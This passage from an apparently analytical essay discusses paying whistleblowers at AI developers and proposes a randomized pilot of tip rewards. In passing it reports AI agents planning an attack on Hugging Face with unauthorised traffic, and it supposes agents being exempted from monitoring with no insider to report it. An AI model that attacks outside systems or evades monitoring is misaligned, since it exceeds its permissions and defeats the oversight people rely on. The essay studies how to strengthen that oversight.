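The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the first fear has not come true, though its dispute with Apollo suggests that the second was reasonable. Whichever account is correct, an employee who has followed the story will probably think that talking to outsiders is riskier than before, so a reward would have to be larger to offset the perceived risk.

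### Fewer people in the room

Dyck and colleagues argue that employees expose so much fraud because little of it can happen without several of them knowing. This may become less true at AI developers. A manager who wanted to exempt some agents from monitoring might once have needed one engineer to change the settings and another to approve the change. An AI agent could do both jobs, and a cash reward would give it no reason to report the manager.

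Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one reports is 64%. If AI does most of the work and only four people know, the chance is 19%. To restore it to 64%, a reward would have to raise each person's chance of reporting from 5% to about 23%, a far larger effect than any found in the research on rewards.

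Rewards will sometimes fail because nobody knows about the problem. An employee could have warned a supervisor that OpenAI's agents were planning to attack Hugging Face only if somebody had noticed the plan. Engineers did see unauthorised traffic in May, and a reward might have prompted a report if the traffic had seemed worth reporting.

For now, people decide which models to train, which tests to skip and whether to overrule the safety team. Other people usually hear about those decisions, so rewards should work better at exposing bad decisions by managers than bad behaviour by agents. A supervisor could keep more people informed, for instance by requiring a developer to tell its whole safety team whenever it exempts agents from monitoring.

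### A pilot with published results

A state could test rewards fairly cheaply. There are too few frontier developers for a useful comparison between those whose informants are paid and those whose informants are not, but the supervisor could compare subjects of tips instead. It might list ten subjects, such as gaps in monitoring, skipped tests and stolen weights, and choose five at random. For a year it would pay a fixed award for confirmed tips on those five and offer only protection to informants on the rest. It should announce the awards on the day they begin and not say whether it will extend them, because employees might otherwise delay a report until it was worth money.

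Examiners would inspect all ten subjects as usual. The main result would be the number of confirmed problems that insiders reported and examiners had missed. If there were 20 on the unpaid subjects and 40 on the paid ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred times. The supervisor could repeat the pilot with the paid and unpaid subjects swapped, in case the subjects first drawn for payment happened to have the most to report.

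The SEC's annual report counts tips by subject but not by quality. The pilot should publish how many tips came from verified employees, how many proved correct, how many hours specialists spent on them and how many informants had told the company first. It should give only totals, because there are so few developers that details could identify an informant.

The supervisor should also test its screeners by mixing 100 false tips written by AI with 20 disguised versions of real ones. If the screeners threw out half of the real ones, a larger reward would be wasted until the supervisor hired better staff. After every serious incident, investigators should ask employees whether they knew about the problem beforehand, and promise not to punish anyone for the answer. If the number who knew fell towards zero over several years, paying insiders would no longer help much.
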